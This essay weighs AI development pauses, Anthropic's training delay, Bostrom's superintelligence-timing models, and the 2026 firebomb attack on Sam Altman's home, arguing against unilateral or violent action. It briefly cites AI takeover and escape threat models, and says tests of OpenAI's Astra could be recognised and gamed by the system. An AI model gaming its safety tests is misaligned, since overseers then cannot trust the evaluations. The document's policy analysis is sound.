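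These are the kinds of preparation that Christiano recommends, and Anthropic can reverse them at any time. But Anthropic has not stopped. It continues its research with the models it already has, and on 9 November it released two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. It is nearly half of a three-month lead over the next American company. Lifland gives a much lower estimate of the delay's effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research and development continue, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a company can lose six weeks of sales from its next model but very little time in the takeoff. But if the delay sets Anthropic's progress back only a few days, it also uses up very little of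 the lead that Alexander wants to save. In that case, the delay is a small sacrifice and gives almost no evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a large one.

Anthropic has also agreed that when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. (Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every developer.) Lifland and his colleagues expect the 14-day rule to do more than the delay. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout a takeoff, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

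Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. On 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the risks section of the prospectus for its public share sale. The piece accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone will decide when its work is good enough for it to resume. The secrecy matters less if the aim is only to improve Anthropic's security, but rivals need to be able to see that Anthropic has slowed down if the aim is to persuade them to do the same.

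### What Amodei says about stopping altogether

In the same essay, as Lifland quotes it, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

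The first reason applies only if other countries continue, so it is no argument against a pause that includes China. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined. If he would not, his objection to stopping doesn't depend on what rivals do. In March, protesters asked the developers to commit to stopping if every other company in the world did. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed informally to something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment.

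Amodei's promise would not clearly require Anthropic to stop even if it found that its next model was too dangerous to train, because it could still believe that somebody could build AI safely later. Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Plan C has the same problem, since the company has to recognise unwelcome evidence when its rivals are close behind and it has most to lose by acting on it.

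Anthropic's current safety policy dropped earlier, firmer commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list also includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". But Mowshowitz reads Amodei as conceding in his November essay that a company can still set an example for the industry from second place or while tied for first. If so, losing a few months of lead would reduce Anthropic's influence over safety less than the remark suggests.

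There is better evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. Anthropic was still a leading developer in November. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, as Rodriguez describes, and also remained at the frontier. These pauses suggest that a company can stop part of its work for weeks or months and recover. Nobody has tried a complete stop, during which a company would also have to keep researchers and investors who might prefer to go elsewhere.

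### How far the curse applies to stopping

The unilateralist's curse is worst when any one actor can impose a permanent result on everyone. A company that stops alone imposes much less, because its rivals can continue and it can start again if it learns that the danger was smaller than it thought. If stopping was a mistake, the company would lose part of its lead, and its customers would go without better AI for some months.

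The curse applies better to continuing than to stopping. If any one developer builds an AI that escapes control, the others' restraint will not undo it. If four companies all plan to stop at the last safe moment, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing it, there is a 59% chance that at least one will miss it. A company that feels sure it has more time should therefore ask why others already want to slow down.

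Alexander would still say that a mistaken stop can do permanent harm, because the most worried company is likely to stop first. If it is also the most careful, it leaves the race to people who worry less. The harm from the curse then comes from which company leaves. The same could happen within a company. If 30% of its staff take the danger seriously and half of them quit, the share falls to about 18%, and those who remain will have less influence over when to stop.

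How much losing the lead matters depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rival. Suppose things go well 75% of the time if the company keeps its lead and stops in time, 60% of the time if a rival leads, and never if the company fails to stop in time. Even if stopping now would certainly lose it the lead, the company should stop if continuing carries more than a 20% chance of failing to stop in time. If things would go well only 30% of the time under the rival, that threshold rises to 60%. The company has to estimate these numbers itself, and it is likely to overestimate its own caution and underestimate its rival's.

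The comparison also assumes that the rival would behave the same way whether or not the careful company raced. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, which shows that developers respond to one another. If stopping made rivals even slightly more careful, the loss in the first example would be less than 15 points. Rivals have shown little sign of becoming more careful so far. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, although Anthropic's delay has been widely known only since the end of November.

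A company applying the principle of conformity could imagine a vote on whether it should stop alone. The heads of the other leading developers would presumably vote no, since none of them has stopped alone, but they have billions of dollars at stake, so their votes should count for less than their knowledge would otherwise justify. The public might vote differently. Rodriguez says about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, though many of them may want every company to slow down rather than just one.

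The head of an AI company could also ask its rivals whether they would stop if it did, and on what conditions, and could have an answer within days. A formal agreement would take longer because, as Amodei pointed out in September, some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. But the company could publish a conditional promise without its rivals' permission, stating what it would stop, what the others would have to do and who could check compliance. It would give up none of its lead unless the others accepted, so even Alexander's argument gives it no reason to delay the offer.

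## Launching superintelligence before a pause becomes permanent

Some people argue for building superintelligence sooner, while it is still possible. They fear that a pause would never end, and that humanity would lose everything a safe superintelligence could do for it. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that if humanity is ever going to build superintelligence, now may be the best time. In wolajacy's view, never building it would be worse than running a moderate existential risk.

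### The investment boom as a window

The essay starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers train it with more computing power. On this view, progress comes from Moore's law, which makes chips better over decades, and from growing investment, which buys more of them now. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. wolajacy cites a plot in which progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for the amount invested. If a pause broke the momentum, restarting would be difficult, so wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest.

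The essay's example of a nervous market is the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Fat Tail Daily's *The trigger, and the rescue* (2026), Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks after he left amid a scandal, and the shares rose 31% in a day. President Trump had pressed for his return. Investors were frightened, but they came back as soon as Huang did, and the government helped to bring him back.

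Debt is a better reason for concern. Fat Tail Daily's *More pain, then huge opportunity* (2026) reports that top-rated American companies had sold a record $1.88 trillion of bonds by early November, including more than $370 billion sold by the AI giants. Companies that borrow to build data centres still have to pay their lenders during a pause. The newsletter predicts a crash and advises readers how to profit from it, so its figures deserve more weight than its forecasts.

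Anthropic's share sale is evidence against this. Although the prospectus disclosed the training delay, the sale raised about $81 billion, the most on record, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price. A short delay at one company is a milder test than a pause across the industry, but developers would still have something to sell during an industry-wide pause. As Rodriguez points out, they could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them.

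METR's best guess is that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which also weakens the claim that investment in computing drives everything. Investors still paid for that research, but if spending fell, progress that comes from AI assistance might slow less than the essay assumes.

The bigger gap in the argument is that an AI winter need not be permanent. Moore's law would continue, as the essay accepts. Suppose spending fell by nine-tenths and stayed there, while the price of computing halved every two years. Developers could afford today's largest training runs again in about seven years. If superintelligence needs a hundred times more computing than that, they would have to wait another thirteen years, a long delay of about twenty years in total.

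Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. The history of AI mostly supports her. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered within about a decade each time. Nuclear power supports her argument less well, because after the late 1970s no company began building a new reactor in the United States for more than thirty years. But other countries kept building them, and a lasting stop to AI would require every capable country to hold back.

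A thirty-year pause is short in human history, but many people alive today would die before it ended. Grace's argument is therefore a good answer to someone who fears superintelligence will never exist, but a weaker one to someone who hopes it will save their parents.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure disease and ageing.

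His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a chance x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing.

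The version of the paper on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The LessWrong version calls this only "plausible", which is easier to defend.

### How long to wait for safety

The second model lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch (1/40 a year), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), P the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and λ the rate at which safety work reduces P. Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as

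λP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is how much risk another year of research removes. The right side is roughly the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a launch that would have gone well. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, at

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for three starting risks. When waiting is worthwhile, it also gives the risk that remains at launch, calculated from the formula.

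| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, the best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. A launch after a short wait can still be dangerous. If researchers remove a tenth of the risk each year, the best policy is to launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

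*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then varies what people care about. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if people also value each extra year less the more years they already have.

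Some combinations give much longer waits. With the 3% discount, a starting risk of 80% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. Nobody alive today would live to benefit, so in a model that counts only existing people, this amounts to never launching.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old and the sick cannot wait long, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks both groups should generally want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

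### Where Bostrom would pause

Researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once they have it to study. Bostrom's third model therefore separates the time until someone can build AGI from any pause between building and deploying it. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

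If developers had such a system today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends at a point where safety progress slows down, so the results depend heavily on when one assumes that happens. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, from 50% to 26% or from 20% to 10%.

The same model can favour reaching AGI faster. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the starting risk is 50%. If people could choose when to build it, the best plan would be to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Alexander's case for saving a lead, this plan relies on late months being worth more than early ones, and it is vulnerable to the leaks and thefts that Christiano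 warns about.

Another model adds safety tests. The decision-maker is initially unsure whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and runs a new test each time research cuts the risk by a fifth. With the rates above, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the risk falls by 10% a year in the five-year period instead of 5%, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years and raises the average risk slightly, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing. In both cases, deciding when to launch based on test results is better than fixing a date in advance. But this requires tests that a system cannot recognise and game, and the tests of OpenAI's Astra did not meet that standard.

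### The risk that a pause never ends

Bostrom does not claim that his models settle policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban. In this scenario politics would make the pause permanent, whereas wolajacy fears that a loss of investment would.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company pauses by using up its own lead, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a movement that treats the idea of superintelligence as shameful. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

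Bostrom finds the first kind of pause relatively attractive, but leads as short as those Amodei describes would not allow the 1.3-year pause that is often best in the model. A pause that long would need an agreement, which would create some risk that the pause never ends.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can be enough to reject it. With Bostrom's life expectancies and no discounting, people alive today should accept a 1.3-year pause that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 8%. If the pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 26%, that threshold rises to about 31%. So if the danger from launching is moderate, wolajacy does not need to show that a pause would probably be permanent.

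Christiano puts the odds of a takeover at about 50%, which casts much doubt on whether the risk is moderate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

### Objections to the timing model

The death rate in Bostrom's model is too high for decisions about the next few years. A constant rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average of 40 years left, but it means 2.5% of people die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people are young enough to have decades left, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies.

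With the correction, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

Using the actual death rate also changes whether a pause is worthwhile if it leads to an AI winter. Suppose a 1.3-year pause cuts the risk from 20% to 10% but sets off a seven-year winter in which safety research stops too. Launching at once is worth 80% as much as a perfectly safe launch today. Pausing is worth 73% at Bostrom's death rate, so it would be a mistake, but about 85% at the actual death rate, so it would be right even if wolajacy's prediction came true.

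Future people are the most important omission. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the chance that humanity dies out from another cause while it waits. In Binder's example, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, this means waiting nearly thirty years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity.

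Someone who counts future people should care very much whether a stop is permanent, since on their view a permanent stop could be almost as bad as extinction. But they have little reason to care whether a stop lasts ten years or thirty. Grace's argument therefore matters most to the people Bostrom's model leaves out.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation for people who are dying now. They think it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence and endangers nobody else. Nobody has yet revived a preserved brain, so those odds are very hard to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure.

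Asking that question would take weeks, and guessing the answer is risky. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to argue that very old people still want to live longer. But people who won't trade more than a month for better health may also be unwilling to gamble all their remaining time, so the old may be less eager for an early launch than the model implies.

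Because a launch cannot be undone, waiting would also be useful for learning how much superintelligence could extend life. The model assumes that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, and its tests measure only how dangerous a system is. If ten years of medical research with weaker AI suggested that superintelligence could add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%.

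Medical research is also a smaller step that makes waiting less harmful. Bostrom allows that specialised AI might produce a treatment for ageing before anyone deploys AGI. If death rates fell to 1/1,400 while a finished system was being tested, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He thinks such a quick fall is unlikely, because new treatments need trials and time to spread, and he worries that dangerous uses of near-AGI systems could raise death rates instead. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

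### Which window is closing

The evidence that a takeoff may be near is stronger than the evidence that a pause would permanently end AI investment. METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, though its size is uncertain. Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to a summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The evidence for a permanent loss of investment is a two-week scare at one company, a lot of debt and an argument about momentum. The debt makes a crash plausible, but it isn't evidence that investors would stay away for decades.

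The boom could also end without a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mentions a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 that could slow progress more than he expects. In June he gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work would arrive by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Given such a forecast, wolajacy is right that the boom may not last long enough. But a pause is only one of several things that could end it, so avoiding one would not guarantee that anyone built superintelligence.

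The case for hurrying also depends on how far away superintelligence is. It is strongest when superintelligence is near enough for the current boom to fund it but far enough away for a pause to prevent it. If superintelligence is only a year away, investors have to stay interested for just that year, and a pause after someone has built it would not undo the work. The boom may well end first if superintelligence is fifteen years away, but that leaves plenty of time to consult before a launch.

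The investment window is easier to track than the takeoff. Bond sales, share prices and spending plans are public, while much of the evidence about takeoff is inside companies that have reasons to hide it. A government that feared an AI winter could also respond as one began, by lending to developers or buying computing time for safety research, but it could do little about a takeoff it discovered too late.

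### The same argument for opposite acts

People who want to stop AI also argue, like wolajacy, that time is short. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) calls on American voters and their representatives to take control from the AI companies, "Not later, not in a year. Now." Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, warns of a possible point of no return in 12 to 18 months, though she says there may be more time. She cites this deadline in asking listeners to change careers, a step they can reverse.

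When a closing window is a reason both to launch superintelligence and to ban it, it isn't a reason to choose one over the other. The choice depends on other questions, such as how dangerous a launch would be, how likely a pause is to last and whose lives count. Other people's judgment is most useful on these questions, and feeling hurried doesn't improve the answers.

A rule that lets people act alone whenever they believe time is running out would apply to both sides. It would help the side that wants to launch, because a single developer can launch, while a lasting stop needs nearly all of them. So anyone who wants AI development to stop has a strong reason to reject the rule, even when it seems to favour them. The Intrinsic Perspective recalls that the passengers on Flight 93 voted before they attacked the hijackers, even though they had only minutes.

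A launch that goes wrong is certainly permanent, while a pause is permanent only if people fail to end it, and they can design it to make that failure less likely. Suppose ten states agree to a pause and any one of them can block its end. If each independently has a 20% chance of objecting when it is time to resume, there is an 89% chance that at least one will object. This veto form of the unilateralist's curse would give wolajacy good reason to worry. If the pause instead expired on a fixed date unless at least six of the ten voted to extend it, the chance of a mistaken extension would be under 1%.

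## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Someone who can't pause an AI company or vote on a treaty may still believe that time is running out. Prosecutors say that a man who feared human extinction from AI tried to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. The man has pleaded not guilty.

FBI agent Alexis Villalobos set out the federal allegations three days later in a *Criminal Complaint* (2026). It alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home before dawn and set fire to the top of a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in, and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt. Two days after the attack, somebody fired a shot from a car near the house, but The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged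 in firebombing* describes this as a separate incident, for which police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun.

### The charges and the defence

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges in California, including two counts of attempted murder. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins alleges that he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces two federal charges, one for attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and one for possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs.

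In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the district's chief federal prosecutor promises to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news reports left out that condition.

The two sides disagree most about the defendant's state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Jenkins said she had seen no evidence of mental illness, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. At a bail hearing in May, Ward said the defendant had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, while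 the prosecutor said he had planned the attack for weeks. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that the judge accepted he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

In June, police were still investigating whether the suspect had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) also reports that the suspect has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking that at the time.

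### Whether he thought the danger was near

People often confuse the belief that AI will certainly kill everyone with the belief that it will do so soon. Someone who is sure of a catastrophe in thirty years has decades to persuade others, while someone who sees a 10% chance of one next month may have almost no time. So imminence, much more than certainty, seems to excuse acting without asking anyone.

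Moreno-Gama apparently thought the danger was near, but the public evidence does not show how near. Villalobos says a document found on Moreno-Gama had a section heading about "our impending extinction". In early December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote "We are close to midnight" on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* found that his language became more urgent in the months before the attack.

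In a more fatalistic essay published early in 2026, he treats the choice to build dangerous AI as one that a few powerful men have already made. In the passages that investigators and reporters have quoted, he expresses urgency but gives no date for the catastrophe and does not explain what would become impossible if he waited.

He also had time to find out what others thought, since four months passed between the December message and the attack. A PauseAI moderator quickly answered that message with a warning that calls for violence would lead to a ban, so he had heard the view of people who shared his fears.

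If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he may not have been able to weigh that answer, and his case would be poor evidence about how people reason when they fear a takeoff. But someone who is not psychotic could hold the same beliefs and think that they justify violence, so the reasoning still needs to be examined separately from his mental state.

### How critics of AI development responded

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The group said Moreno-Gama had joined its chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other role. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI warned that if worried people have no peaceful way to campaign, more of them may act alone.

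The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), released the day of the attack, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

Despite these condemnations, the attack drew attention to critics of AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how this happened to two groups that both said the suspect had never been a member. Fortune (2026) included the firebomb in an account of resistance to AI, along with open letters from academics and a strike by Hollywood writers. Jenkins said the country should reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" used about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Her remark could apply to anyone who says publicly that AI may kill everyone, including people who say so to get a law passed.

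The attack seems to have done limited damage to AI's critics. Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development five months later, and most Americans still think AI is moving too fast. But nobody died in the attack, and a murder would probably have hurt the critics much more.

### If the danger really were imminent

Even if a takeoff were a few months away and would probably kill everyone, an attack on the head of one company would not prevent it, because the company's researchers, computers and models would remain. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and although he returned within five days, nobody expected AI development to end without him. The AI Futures Project estimates that even Anthropic's deliberate training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. An attack seems unlikely to delay a frightened or grieving company by more than that, and it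 would not delay the company's close rivals at all.

A law or an agreement between governments could provide more time, and violence puts both at risk. Suppose an attack had a 1% chance of delaying dangerous AI by a month, that such a delay would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that an international agreement would cut it by 30 percentage points. The attack would then make extinction more likely if it reduced the chance of an agreement by more than one in 30,000, and this calculation leaves out the harm to the victims.

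Research on protest movements does not show that violence would make an agreement more likely by frightening governments into dealing with moderate critics. A commentator quoted by KRDO said it was "not unusual" for movements to "produce a radical flank", and sociologists have studied whether such a flank helps. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights groups received more outside money as other groups became more radical, but radical demands are different from killing. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns in 2015 and found no benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle. Armed struggles were associated with lower public participation, which made success less likely. Most of those campaigns were against governments or occupiers, so the comparison with AI is loose.

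The official response in April was also a setback for anyone who wanted the companies restrained. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders". Officials may find it harder to listen to AI executives' critics when they have to protect the executives from them.

Nobody can undo a killing when forecasts change, as takeoff forecasts did in autumn 2026. A campaigner who resigns from a job or calls for a ban because of a mistaken forecast can still find another job or withdraw the call. The unilateralist's curse is also at its worst with violence, because millions of people are physically able to attack somebody.

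### Yudkowsky on breaking rules for a good end

Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he argued against this kind of reasoning in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argues that someone who sincerely believes the tribe would be better off under new leadership may seize power and then use it for personal benefit. If ancestors who did this had more children, people today may have inherited both the sincere belief and the selfish behaviour, and they would feel righteous and be unaware of any other motive.

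Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". People whose brains work this way should expect harmful acts to sometimes look justified when they are not. If they find themselves thinking that they must make an exception to a rule against killing just this once, that thought is weak evidence that they should, and a good reason to suspect a mistake.

Yudkowsky judges acts by their consequences, and he supports the rule because he thinks the consequences are worse when people allow themselves exceptions. He accepts that in a society of AIs without this flaw, it could be right for one of them to kill an innocent person to save five. He will not say the same of himself, because he could never be as certain of the facts as the example requires. The philosopher R. M. Hare drew a similar distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981) between an "archangel" who could work out the best act every time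 and ordinary people, who do better with firm rules.

In *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy*, posted on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people who think humanity is almost certain to lose should judge their work by how much it improves the odds of survival, however low those odds are. By this measure, a reckless plan that lowers the odds is bad even when they are already small. He warned that desperate people tend to assume that whatever their plan needs will turn out to be true. He added that he was relatively safe to be around while the world was ending, because he knew that no extreme and unethical act would save it.

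That last claim is about whether violence works, so it could be false in some cases. Yudkowsky himself has discussed large-scale acts using AI, and he would let states bomb a data centre under a treaty. Telling someone that no act of violence is effective won't stop them if they think they have found one that is. The 2008 argument is more useful because it gives them a reason to distrust that belief.

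### Whether the rule can have no exceptions

Many philosophers think no moral rule of this kind holds in every possible case. If killing one innocent person were certain to save everyone else on earth, and nothing else could, most people would find it hard to call the killing wrong. Michael Moore and other "threshold deontologists" hold that rules against harming people apply until obeying them would be catastrophic. Extinction would be above any plausible threshold.

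Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the best-known account of such an exception. In a "supreme emergency", he argues, a country may break even the rule against attacking civilians, but only if the danger is both close and of the most terrible kind. He thinks Britain may have met this test when it began bombing German cities, since it then stood almost alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at Germany. But the British government, even with a cabinet, a parliament and an intelligence service, kept using the exception after the emergency had passed. It went on bombing cities for years after it had powerful allies and other means of attack, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died in that later period.

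The usual reply to the objection is that the imagined cases assume knowledge that nobody has in real ones. Henry Shue made this point about torture in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006). In the ticking bomb story, the police know that there is a bomb, that they have the right man and that torture will make him talk in time. Yudkowsky refuses to imagine himself with perfect knowledge for the same reason, although he admits that the refusal can look like a dodge.

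A rough calculation shows how much the missing knowledge matters. Suppose one person in a million will ever be able to prevent a catastrophe by killing someone, and one in a thousand will wrongly become convinced that they can. Even if everyone in the first group recognises their situation, only about one in a thousand of the people who are convinced will be right.

Mistaken killings can make extinction more likely by discrediting the people who are trying to prevent it lawfully. This weakens the objection that saving eight billion people once would be worth a thousand pointless killings, which would be a strong objection to the rule if those killings harmed only their victims. If the one justified killing lowered the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points, the thousand mistaken ones would cancel that benefit by raising the risk by an average of 0.05 points each. The huge stakes are a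 reason both for and against an exception, so they don't justify one by themselves.

English judges ruled on a real emergency of this kind in 1884. Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens had been adrift in a lifeboat for almost three weeks when they killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and ate him with a third sailor. A ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that they would probably have died without eating him, but the judges held that necessity was no defence to murder. Lord Coleridge asked who was to judge this sort of necessity, since the person who stood to gain would be deciding whether someone else must die. The court sentenced both men to death, but the government reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

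The law can thus keep a rule without exceptions and still be merciful to someone who broke it in a real emergency. Anyone certain that a killing would save the world should be willing to accept life in prison for it, so the rule would give most people a reason to reconsider without stopping the rare person who is right.

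## Preparing the means to slow down before deciding to

Governments and companies can make waiting much safer by preparing for quick action before they decide whether to act. People who fear a takeoff often overlook this option and think they must either act alone today or wait and perhaps lose the chance. An inspector who already works inside an AI company, or a law that already lets an agency halt a training run, could save weeks if the evidence became alarming, without committing anyone to stopping AI. Four proposals from 2026 rely on this idea, and they differ in how much they would restrict AI companies in the meantime.

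### Tools, staff and contingency plans

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

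The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this let people sign even if they doubted that the time to intervene had come. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wants developers to start designing the mechanisms for slowing down before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said that the effort has to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

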